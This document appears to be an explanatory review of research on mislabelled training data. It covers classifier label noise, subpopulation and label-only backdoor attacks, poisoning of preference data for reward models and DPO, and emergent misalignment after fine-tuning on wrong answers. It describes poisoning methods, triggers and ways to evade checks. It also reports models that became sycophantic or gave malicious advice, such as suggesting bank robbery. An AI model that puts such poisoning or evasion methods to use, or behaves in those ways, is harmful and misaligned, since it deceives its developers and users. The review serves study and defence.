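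## Experiments that put wrong labels into classifiers

The calculations for the red cars describe an ideal learner. To find out what real classifiers do, researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, make some of them wrong, and train a model on it. They know which labels are wrong, so they can measure true accuracy, which a developer with faulty data cannot do.

In most of these experiments, researchers add the wrong labels with a program rather than asking annotators to mislabel. The results therefore show how a given pattern of errors affects a model, but not how often annotators produce that pattern. Most teams also test only on correct labels, so few experiments directly measure how well a faulty model scores on a test set whose labels come from the same source as its training labels.

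### Networks can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as dog and truck. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned to reproduce all the random labels. It scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would achieve. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network reproduced 95.20% of about a million random labels. Standard techniques for discouraging memorisation mostly failed to prevent it.

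When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. As the theory suggests, random errors harm a network that memorises them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the networks' ability to fit random labels to imply that they are not restricted to simple rules, which makes it hard to explain why they do so well on new data when the labels are real.

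Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They started with correctly labelled images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one. Even with 100, their best network got 91% of a correctly labelled test set right. On CIFAR-10, another image dataset, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

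The 91% is less surprising given that the correct label is still the most common one, by a narrow margin. A tenth of the random digit labels are right by chance, so of every 101 labels, about 11 are correct and each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10. About 89% of the labels are therefore wrong, just under the 90% limit for errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks can tolerate evenly spread errors up to this limit if they have unlimited data.

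Zhang and colleagues overwrote correct labels, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept them all and added wrong ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. The network also needed more correct examples as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, it needed about 2,000 correct examples when each had ten random labels added, and about 10,000 when each had fifty.

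Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong digits more likely than others, with 20 unreliable labels per correct one. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. In all these tests, the chance of an error could depend on the image's class but not on anything else about the image, and they explicitly assumed that no adversary chose the errors. They did not test errors caused by annotators sharing a belief about one kind of image.

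### Isolated errors are learned late

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on training data, concludes that deep learning models do not inherently distinguish between correct and incorrect labels. This suggests that a network fits wrong labels as closely as right ones, which is true at the end of training if the network has matched every label, but not at every earlier point.

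In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 20% and 80% of the training labels randomised. Accuracy on validation images, which kept their original labels, peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they memorised the random labels. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and fit the exceptions later. Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation with little loss of accuracy on real data.

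*Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes the delay to the direction in which each example pushes the model. Isolated wrong labels push in inconsistent directions early in training and largely cancel out, while correctly labelled images of the same class push in the same direction.

Consistent wrong labels also push the model in the same direction. Suppose that early in training the red-car model gives every car a 10% chance of being a van. If the 400 wrong labels are scattered over all 5,000 cars, they raise the van score with a total force of 400 × 0.9 = 360. The 4,600 correct labels lower it with a force of 4,600 × 0.1 = 460, so the score falls overall. If the 400 wrong labels are all on red cars, they raise the van score for red cars with the same force of 360, but the 100 correctly labelled red cars lower it with a force of only 10. Once the model can respond to colour, it can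 reduce its loss by learning one rule about red cars instead of memorising 400 separate images.

We should therefore expect a network to learn wrong labels much earlier when they follow a consistent pattern than when the same number are isolated errors. The network may still learn the general difference between cars and vans first, especially if red cars are rare. Arpit and colleagues planted only random errors, so their experiment does not show how early a network learns a false rule.

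Many developers stop training when validation accuracy peaks, which limits how much the model memorises isolated errors. As the red-car example showed, this does not work for a shared error if the validation labels contain it too. Dropout is unlikely to help either, because the false rule is a pattern, and dropout hinders learning patterns less than it hinders memorising.

### Errors from image searches

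Randomly flipped labels are easy to create but may not resemble real errors. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared them with errors from Google image searches. The team searched for the class names in two image datasets and paid workers to check whether each image matched its search term. This produced 54,400 wrongly labelled images for Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of objects, and 12,629 for Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car. The team then replaced between 0% and 80% of the training images with these, or flipped labels at random at the same rates, and tested every network on correct labels.

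The search errors usually did less harm. The figures below are the best accuracy that ordinary training reached on the clean test images, averaged over the ten error rates.

| Dataset and starting point | Random flips | Search errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, untrained network | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained network | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, untrained network | 53.8% | 77.7% |
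| Stanford Cars, pretrained network | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks cope better with wrong search results because these often look like the thing searched for. Many of the images also show something outside the dataset's classes. Rolnick and colleagues had found that such images did only about half as much damage as mislabelled images from within the classes. An annotator who calls a red car a van makes the more damaging kind of error, because cars and vans are both classes in the dataset. The limited harm from search errors is therefore poor evidence that annotators' errors do little harm.

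The results with search errors also complicate the finding that networks learn correct patterns first. With random flips, accuracy fell well below its peak by the end of training, as in Arpit and colleagues' experiment. With search errors it fell much less, and on Stanford Cars hardly at all. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that networks may not learn the correct patterns first when errors are realistic, and warn that stopping training early may be less effective. Alternatively, the networks may have memorised these errors late as well but lost little accuracy by doing so.

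### Errors that annotators really made

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, planted labelling errors that people had made. Their main dataset has 1,827 tweets, divided into 26,435 words and symbols. Seventeen experts had labelled each item with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Crowd workers later labelled the same tweets, and their majority vote differed from the experts' labels on 20.46% of the items. Chong and colleagues treated the experts' labels as true and replaced growing numbers of them, up to about 20%, with the crowd's wrong ones. They then trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each version and measured its accuracy against both faulty and correct test labels.

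Random label flips lowered the model's measured accuracy but left its true accuracy high, much as theory predicts. Adding more of the crowd majority's errors steadily lowered true accuracy, while measured accuracy appeared to rise.

In another test, the team trained 40 versions of a model on each of several faulty datasets and used a faulty validation set to pick the best.

| Dataset | Wrong labels planted | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
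|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, errors of the crowd majority | 20.46% | 89.3% | 82.0% |
| Tweets, errors of dissenting individuals | 5% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| IMDB film reviews | 5% | 90.1% | 94.2% |
| Amazon product reviews | 5% | 88.3% | 91.0% |

In the first row, a developer would have overestimated the model's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. If the test set contained the same share of errors as the whole dataset, a model that agreed with the experts on every item would have scored only about 79.5%, almost ten points below the faulty model. To reach its score of 89.3%, the faulty model would also have had to reproduce at least 48% of the crowd's wrong labels.

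Correcting the validation set barely helped Chong and colleagues choose a more accurate model. When they used the experts' labels to pick the best of the 40 versions, its true accuracy was 82.1% instead of 82.0%. All 40 had learned from the crowd's labels, so none was much more accurate.

In the other three rows, the developer would have underestimated the model. In the tweets with 5% of the labels wrong, the errors came from individuals who disagreed with the final label. People who dissent for different reasons produce scattered errors that are hard to predict with a model. The first two rows differ in both the number and the source of errors, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the source. The experiment with gradually increasing errors is better evidence that the source matters, because it compares different kinds of error at the same rates.

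Chong and colleagues also looked at the probability the trained model gave each wrong label. Random flips stood out clearly as improbable, but the probabilities for human errors overlapped much more with those for correct labels, which we would expect if the model had learned some of those errors as patterns. This overlap makes human errors harder for error-detection tools to find.

These results limit two earlier conclusions. The tolerance for wrong labels that Rolnick and colleagues found does not extend to errors that people share. Jiang and colleagues had recommended a pretrained model as a simple way to deal with wrong labels, but in this experiment a pretrained model learned many of the crowd's errors.

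There is no evidence that the crowd workers mislabelled deliberately. Grammatical categories are difficult, and the workers may have applied them differently from the experts. The experiment shows that a model can learn errors that most annotators share and score higher as a result, but the evidence for the higher score comes from one small dataset and one task.

### The same errors in training and validation

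*The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klaw, 2025) reports an experiment that addresses the problem of same-source testing even more directly. The paper is about training data for defence, intelligence and disaster response, and argues that developers in these fields should label fewer items and choose them more carefully.

Cook and Klaw first added artificial errors to a training set at several rates. Accuracy fell as the errors increased, though not linearly. When they put the same errors into both the training and validation sets, the models appeared to perform well even with up to 25% of the labels wrong. They also compared models trained and validated on clean labels with models trained and validated on faulty ones. They report that validation scores stayed high on the faulty labels although true performance had worsened. They conclude that a developer may not discover such errors until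 the system fails in use.

Cook and Klaw give very little information about how they ran this experiment. Their work concerns computer vision, but they don't name the dataset or the model, or say how many times they trained it. They call the errors systematic without explaining which items they mislabelled or how they chose the wrong labels. They also say they quantified how far shared errors inflate validation scores, but they report neither the size of the inflation nor the models' accuracy on correct labels.

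The 25% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the errors were designed. If the errors followed a rule visible in the images, a model that learned the rule perfectly would have a measured accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 75%. If they were random, even a perfect model would have a measured accuracy of about 75%. High validation scores therefore suggest that the planted errors were easy to predict. The experiment doesn't test whether annotators' errors are equally predictable.

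Cook and Klaw also have an interest in the conclusion, because Klaw works for Figure Eight Federal, a data-labelling company, and their paper promotes their own labelling method. Their result may still be right, since it agrees with the theory and with what Chong and colleagues found on the tweets, but another team could not repeat the experiment from the published description. Chong and colleagues' study is stronger evidence because it identifies the data and the model, describes the errors, and reports both accuracies.

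The same problem arises when developers test whether a language model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes such a test and notes that every test that uses human labels as its reference is limited, because a model that repeats the humans' errors will agree with them. In a simulation where the humans and the model shared a bias, the test passed a worse model only 2% of the time. Shared errors therefore don't always mislead a test, though the simulation covers only the kind of bias its designers built in.

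### Errors confined to one group

The number of wrong labels can be a poor guide to the harm they do. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows this with a simulated drug trial in which three annotators record harmful side effects. The first makes random errors. The second and third are more accurate overall, but the second misses side effects mainly among patients who took the drug, and the third mainly among those who did not. The estimated effect of the drug is 0.62 with the first annotator's labels, 0.37 with the second's and 1.43 with the third's. The random errors distort the estimate least. This simulation concerns a statistical estimate, but experiments on classifiers suggest the same conclusion.

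Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to make classifiers fail on one group of items without affecting their performance on the rest. They defined the groups either by recorded attributes, such as age and race, or by how similar the items' representations were in a neural network. They then added wrongly labelled examples from the chosen group to the training data.

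Adding 126 images to a CIFAR-10 training set of 25,000, or about 0.5%, was enough to produce an error rate of 74% in one group. In a comparable test on the five worst-affected groups, a pretrained network's accuracy fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points within the group but only about 1.3 points outside it.

Groups that people would recognise were also vulnerable, though usually less so. In a dataset for predicting income, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In a dataset for identifying gender from faces, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. That network was given only the images, without age or race, so it must have inferred the group from them.

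The headline figures describe the groups where the attack worked best, not typical ones. The attack also depended on knowing the model. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different network to define the groups in CIFAR-10, even the worst-hit group lost only about 16 points. They also added wrong examples and left the correct ones in place, so their method resembles contributing false data more than an annotator mislabelling existing data.

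In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) changed existing labels, which is closer to what a mislabelling annotator does. They ran 1,626 experiments on income records, online comments and photographs of celebrities, which they grouped by attributes that people had recorded. In the stronger attacks, they made two thirds of a group's labels wrong and measured how much accuracy the model lost on correctly labelled items from that group.

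In one group of 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists, Gupta and colleagues marked two thirds as toxic. The smallest language model they tested then lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on such comments, while a larger version of the same model lost 82 points. The error rate in the labels was the same for both, so mislabelling more than half of a group was not enough by itself to make a model learn the opposite rule. The model also had to be capable of treating the group separately from other comments.

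Across all three datasets, the attacks harmed larger models more on average, especially in medium-sized groups. In very large groups, they harmed models of every size about equally, and in the smallest groups they did little damage to any model. This agrees with the theory that a model needs enough examples of a group to learn an exception for it. It also suggests that a false belief about a very rare kind of item may do less harm than one would expect from the share of wrong labels.

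Rolnick and colleagues had found the opposite for random errors, which larger networks tolerated better. The two results are compatible, because extra capacity may help a network find the correct pattern among scattered errors but also lets it learn a separate rule for a small group. So a developer can't assume that a larger model will be safer, at least when annotators share a belief about a group.

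Neither Jagielski and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues used a same-source test set, so they did not measure how much of the damage one would have hidden. Both studies also used models that are small by 2026 standards, so the trend with size may not continue in much larger ones.

### A hidden trigger planted through labels

In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular signal, called a trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Attackers usually add the trigger to some of the training images and change their labels, so developers who control their own images could think they are safe.

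In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that an attacker can teach a classifier a wrong pattern by changing only its training labels. They used a computer search to choose which 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to change, without altering the images. The trained network then gave the attacker's answer for 99.4% of the test images that contained the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 1.8%.

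A correctly labelled test set would not reveal this backdoor, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. A developer could notice the small loss of accuracy only by comparing the model with one trained on correct labels. In the case of the red cars, by contrast, a developer with correct test labels could at least count the errors.

Jha and colleagues present dishonest crowd workers as one possible source of the attack, but beyond any shared belief, the attacker needs computing power, technical skill and control over the labels of carefully selected images across the dataset. An annotator who labels a random batch by hand would have little chance of producing the right combination of labels. The experiment is better evidence of what an organised group or a compromised labelling company could do.

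*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 3% of the labels changed. One trigger worked on an average of 99.7% of the relevant test images over three runs, and ordinary accuracy fell by about three points. A second trigger worked on only 32.4% in a single run, compared with 99.9% in the original experiments, so the attack works but is less dependable than the first results suggested. Dey and Islam also found that the network's internal representation of the images was a poor guide to which labels were wrong, because the network had learned it from the same labels.

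## Experiments that falsify the human ratings behind language models

The classifiers in these experiments choose from a fixed list of labels, while a language model writes free text, and most requests have no single right answer for an annotator to record. Developers therefore train a reward model on preference labels, and a rater who wants to mislabel only has to mark the worse answer as better.

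Researchers, not working raters, created the false data in the experiments below. They swapped labels with a program, had a language model write false examples, or simulated the votes of a dishonest user.

### How a swapped label moves the scores

For each request and answer, a reward model computes a single number r, the score. To turn scores into predictions about raters, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, write the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B as

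P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training applies the same loss as for the classifiers to the rater's recorded choice.

Suppose that A is the better answer and the reward model already gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. A correct label widens the gap between the two answers' scores with a force of 0.12, while a swapped label narrows it with a force of 0.88. The two forces vary with the prediction but always add up to 1, so swapping a correct label always changes the force on the gap by 1.

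*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a corresponding result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. The paper shows that, for a simplified kind of language model, swapping one label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector that depends on the two answers and not on how far training has progressed.

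This gives a minimum number of swaps for anyone who wants training to end at a particular target model. Let g be the gradient that the honest labels would produce at that target, which measures how strongly they would pull the model away from it. The swaps have to cancel g, and each can contribute at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. Therefore

number of swaps ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Since g is a sum over all the honest pairs, doubling the number of honest labels that oppose the target roughly doubles the minimum number of swaps. Honest labels on unrelated subjects add little to g, so they offer little protection. Meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient, because some targets cannot be reached with any set of swaps.

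In a follow-up, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), the same three researchers point out that a developer can calculate the size of each possible shift before training. The shift is largest for pairs whose answers differ most in the features the model uses, and is the same whichever answer the rater chose. A developer can therefore identify the labels that would do the most harm if false, but can't tell from this which labels are false.

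### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

When raters disagree about a type of pair, the reward model's predicted probability that an answer is preferred settles at the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief and 40% prefer answers that correct it, agreeing answers end up scoring higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The next stage of training can turn this small lead into a large change in behaviour.

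Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this stage. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what users believe even when they are wrong. The language model starts with some probability π₀(y) of giving answer y. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(k r(y))

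where k is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training favours the score over staying close to the original model. If all agreeing answers have a lead of 0.41 over all corrections, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by 1.5 to the power k. Suppose the original model agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time. At k = 1 it will agree 27% of the time, at k = 5 about 65%, and at k = 10 about 94%.

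A simpler method, best-of-N, has the language model write N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If every agreeing answer scores above every correction, the size of the lead doesn't matter, and the method picks an agreeing answer whenever there is one. If each answer has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of N answers agrees is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four answers and 97% for sixteen. Real reward models also respond to other qualities, such as clarity, so the ranking is rarely so one-sided.

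Shapira and colleagues show that sycophancy increases if the average of exp(k r) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections, where r is an answer's reward score and k is the strength of optimisation. When k is large, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can raise their average above that of corrections, even if corrections score better on the whole. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original model's probability of agreeing. A model that almost never agrees with a given falsehood will hardly change, because optimisation only amplifies behaviour the model already shows. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this bias predicted the direction in which the language model's behaviour drifted. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model that was too agreeable.

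### Why accuracy on held-out pairs barely moves

The standard check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred. Suppose a developer holds out 10,000 pairs, and 200 of them compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. If the raters of those pairs are honest and the reward model gets all 200 wrong, its accuracy is two percentage points lower than if it got them all right. Because raters often disagree, reward models in the experiments below reach only about 70% accuracy, so a developer could easily mistake a two-point drop for ordinary variation.

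If the held-out raters also favour agreement, the faulty model scores higher. If they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the faulty reward model, which always favours agreement, matches 120 of the 200 labels, while one that always favours correction matches 80.

Raters could share a bias without intending to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in raters' state while they work systematically distort their labels, and whether a distortion many raters share persists through the reward model into later training.

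Pairwise accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, whereas optimisation pushes the language model towards the answers with the highest scores. If the faulty pattern is rare among the test answers but scores very highly, it will have a large effect on the language model but almost none on accuracy.

### Swapping labels to get longer answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 330,000 pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer is less harmful. They swapped 5% of the labels to make a language model write longer answers, which cost more where customers pay by length. In one version, they chose the swaps at random from pairs in which the shorter answer had been labelled less harmful. In another, they chose pairs in which the answers were about equally safe but differed greatly in length. They then trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train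 LLaMA-7B, a small language model by today's standards.

| Preference labels | Reward model's accuracy on safety | Average answer length, in tokens | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69.9% | 63 | 7.4% |
| 5% swapped at random | 69.9% | 74 | 13.7% |
| 5% swapped by selection | 69.0% | 86 | 9.9% |

With the selected swaps, the language model gave a longer answer than the unaltered model on 73% of test prompts. The random swaps almost doubled the share of harmful answers but left the reward model's accuracy unchanged to the first decimal place, so a developer who checked only the reward model would have missed the increase.

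A more specific measure did show the change. Wang, Wu and colleagues counted how often the reward model scored the longer of two test answers higher, and this rose from 42% to 50% with the selected swaps.

In a further test, the researchers swapped labels only on questions beginning with "How". The reward model's accuracy on safety fell from 71% to 60% on those questions and rose from 69.7% to 70.1% on all others. As with the error on red cars, a developer could find this one by reporting accuracy for the affected group, but few would think to group questions by their first word.

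The selection method assumed access to the whole dataset, which Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge is a worst case. An individual rater sees only a small part of the dataset. The random version is closer to what a group of raters could do if they agreed to favour long answers, but each would still have to label most pairs honestly to keep the falsified share at 5%.

### Adding false pairs

In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a language model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. They had another language model write such answers and added them to two public datasets as the preferred answers in new pairs. The false pairs made up 1% of the larger dataset and about 5% of the smaller.

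Reward models trained with and without the false data had the same average accuracy on the original kind of pair on the smaller dataset (71.8%) and almost the same on the larger (72.7% and 72.6%). When Baumgärtner and colleagues paired a planted answer with the answer that raters had originally preferred, the reward models trained on false pairs chose the planted one 88% and 90% of the time, compared with 22% and 65% for those trained on clean data.

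The language model then went through three rounds of best-of-N training, with 32 answers per prompt. In 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, name and sentiment, the share of answers with the planted content grew over the rounds and reached at least 10%. When the aim was praise, the model from the smaller dataset praised the chosen name in at least 95% of its answers, for all six names. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases the share stayed at 3% or less.

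Baumgärtner and colleagues also put the planted answers into the examples from which the language model first learned to respond. They estimate that false preference pairs alone would probably succeed only if the model already mentioned the name in more than about 5% of its answers. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that a behaviour must already be present for optimisation to increase it. Ordinary raters who can only choose between answers would therefore find it easier to promote an existing behaviour than to introduce a new one.

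Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, ran similar tests on 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one set, they altered 3% of the pairs so that the model would mention a brand or a political topic. In the other, they swapped the labels on 5% of the pairs to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. In both sets, they included a trigger phrase in the false pairs to plant a backdoor.

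Averaged over four topics, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Swapped labels made answers much less helpful in every model but had little effect on honesty. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2% of their clean versions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the fault.

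In one experiment, Fu and colleagues used the current year as the trigger. The training requests mentioned a year from 2022 to 2025, and false labels appeared only on those that mentioned 2024 or 2025. One model's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier two years and 27 for the later two. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, neither of which had appeared in training. The model had evidently learned something like "from 2024 onwards" rather than two separate exceptions.

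Fu and colleagues also varied the share of false data between 0.01% and 5%. The logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with the share, although the fit ranged from fair to nearly perfect. They conclude that even a minimal amount of false data can change a model's behaviour dramatically, but their formula suggests a more cautious reading. If each extra percentage point multiplies the frequency by a constant, a frequency that starts near zero rises very little at first, and most of the increase comes at higher shares.

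### False votes from users

Companies also collect ratings from the public, through buttons that let users vote an answer up or down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what a dishonest user could achieve with these votes. The user can't write the answers but can phrase a request so that the model sometimes produces a false statement, and then vote for it. The researchers simulated these votes and mixed them with ordinary feedback. Their main experiments used a model with seven billion parameters and 2,000 training examples, of which 10% were false.

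One false claim described an invented African animal called a wag. The model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the team had phrased the requests. Its score on a small general-knowledge test, which contained no questions about wags, stayed at around 60%, compared with 63% before.

When Hillel and colleagues asked the model an open-ended question about what a wag was, it went back to its original answer. It gave the false answer in 16% of cases only after they enlarged the dataset to 10,000 examples and made half of them false. The model picked up insecure programming habits more easily. With the original 10% of false votes, it used an insecure setting in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. The team suggests that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already knows how to do than to make it deny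 what it knows. The effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, the false claim appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

For false financial news, the number of false votes mattered more than their share. The untrained model chose the false headline 34% of the time, and after training with 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, it chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think the ordinary votes were about other subjects and so failed to dilute the false ones. Yang and colleagues' bound supports this explanation, since honest labels counteract a false claim only if they are relevant to it. A company can therefore collect millions of honest votes and still have very few on the subject a dishonest user chooses.

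Dishonest users have obvious motives, such as promoting a product. Paid raters can also have a motive to lie if the developer's method for combining their preferences rewards exaggeration. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some existing methods do. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the behaviour that is best for the least satisfied rater. In the paper's example, answer A is worth 1/2 to both raters, while answer B is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. If both are truthful, the method picks A, because the least satisfied rater gets 1/2 instead of 3/8. But if the first rater pretends that A is worth almost nothing to them, the method picks B, and they gain 1/4. The proof does not establish whether any raters have actually lied for this reason.

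### Random swaps and raters who do not notice

The earlier experiments planted particular faults, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how randomly swapped labels affect reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

Random swaps should shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. If 90% of raters prefer answer A, its score leads by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. After random swaps of 16% of the labels, about 77% of the recorded labels favour A, and its lead falls to 1.2. Wu's results were close to this. The smaller model's average gap halved when 16% of the labels were false, and the larger model's halved at 33%. Pairwise accuracy fell much less. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, although its choice differed from the clean model's on 11% of pairs. Almost as many pairs must have gone from wrong to right as from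 right to wrong.

A smaller gap would do no harm if the order of the answers stayed the same, so Wu also tested best-of-N selection on 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each. As the share of false labels rose, the chosen answers got worse, and at 50% they were no better than answers picked at random. Wu measured quality with the clean reward model's scores, not human ratings, so these results depend on that model's accuracy. The top scores from every faulty reward model still rose as the number of candidates grew. They were bound to rise, because the highest score in a larger set is rarely lower than in a smaller one, so the increase gives the developer no information about quality.

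The effect also depended on which labels were false. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the smaller model reversed its choice on 40% of pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed its choice on only 23%. Close calls are also the labels that a project manager is least able to dispute. A rater who falsified only the close calls would probably pass most gold questions and still do a lot of damage.

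In another of Wu's experiments, fifty people compared pairs of answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. The participants missed the swap in 91% of these cases, and many praised specific features of the answer they had rejected. Asking annotators about their labels again is one of the few checks on intent, and this result weakens it. If someone else has altered the labels, the annotators may defend choices they never made. However, the page did not show the two answers side by side, and people might have objected more often if they had compared both again.

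Accidental errors in preference labels can also go unnoticed, even on a large scale. Wu cites a programming mistake in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset that both Fu et al. and Hillel et al. drew on. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. No one noticed the mistake until someone inspected the data by hand, months after release.

### Wrong example answers

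A language model can learn from example answers before or instead of learning from ratings, a process called fine-tuning. Each example pairs a request with an answer to imitate. The answer is the label, so someone who wanted to mislabel would write a bad answer.

Training a model on bad answers in one subject can make it behave badly in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

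In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. The team fine-tuned separate copies of the model and tested them on 44 questions about other matters. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

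Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced misaligned responses, while training on correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. This matters for quality control because reviewers are also more likely to miss subtle errors.

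A model instructed to be wrong wrote these answers, so the fine-tuned copies might have picked up traces of that intent from the text. To check this, the OpenAI team ran a second experiment without example answers. A reasoning model wrote its own answers, and an automatic grader gave higher scores to inaccurate ones. This model also became misaligned, although it received only scores. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to linking false ratings with broad misbehaviour, but its grader was a program that rewarded errors consistently, unlike a group of raters in which only some are dishonest.

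### Why the damage spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. Several features became more active after the model was fine-tuned on wrong answers. The most influential one, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to lines spoken by morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original model made it give misaligned responses, and weakening the feature in a misaligned copy improved that copy's behavior.

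Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the loss by making the model act more like them. The model then shows their other habits too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned responses up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the explanation, but does not show that removing such stories would prevent the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent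 Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies by question, and they could partly predict which questions would go wrong from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

If the explanation is right, the effect may depend on what kind of person would write the wrong answers. Annotators who sincerely held a mistaken belief about car maintenance would probably write like ordinary helpful people. The researchers' wrong answers were wrong on purpose, so it is unclear whether a model that learned from sincere mistakes would also become malicious.

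### How many wrong answers it takes

The OpenAI team tested how much bad data it takes to misalign the model by keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples and varying the share of wrong answers. Misaligned responses appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. These shares are high for a dataset that a developer believes is sound, but the team warns that lower shares may also cause misalignment.

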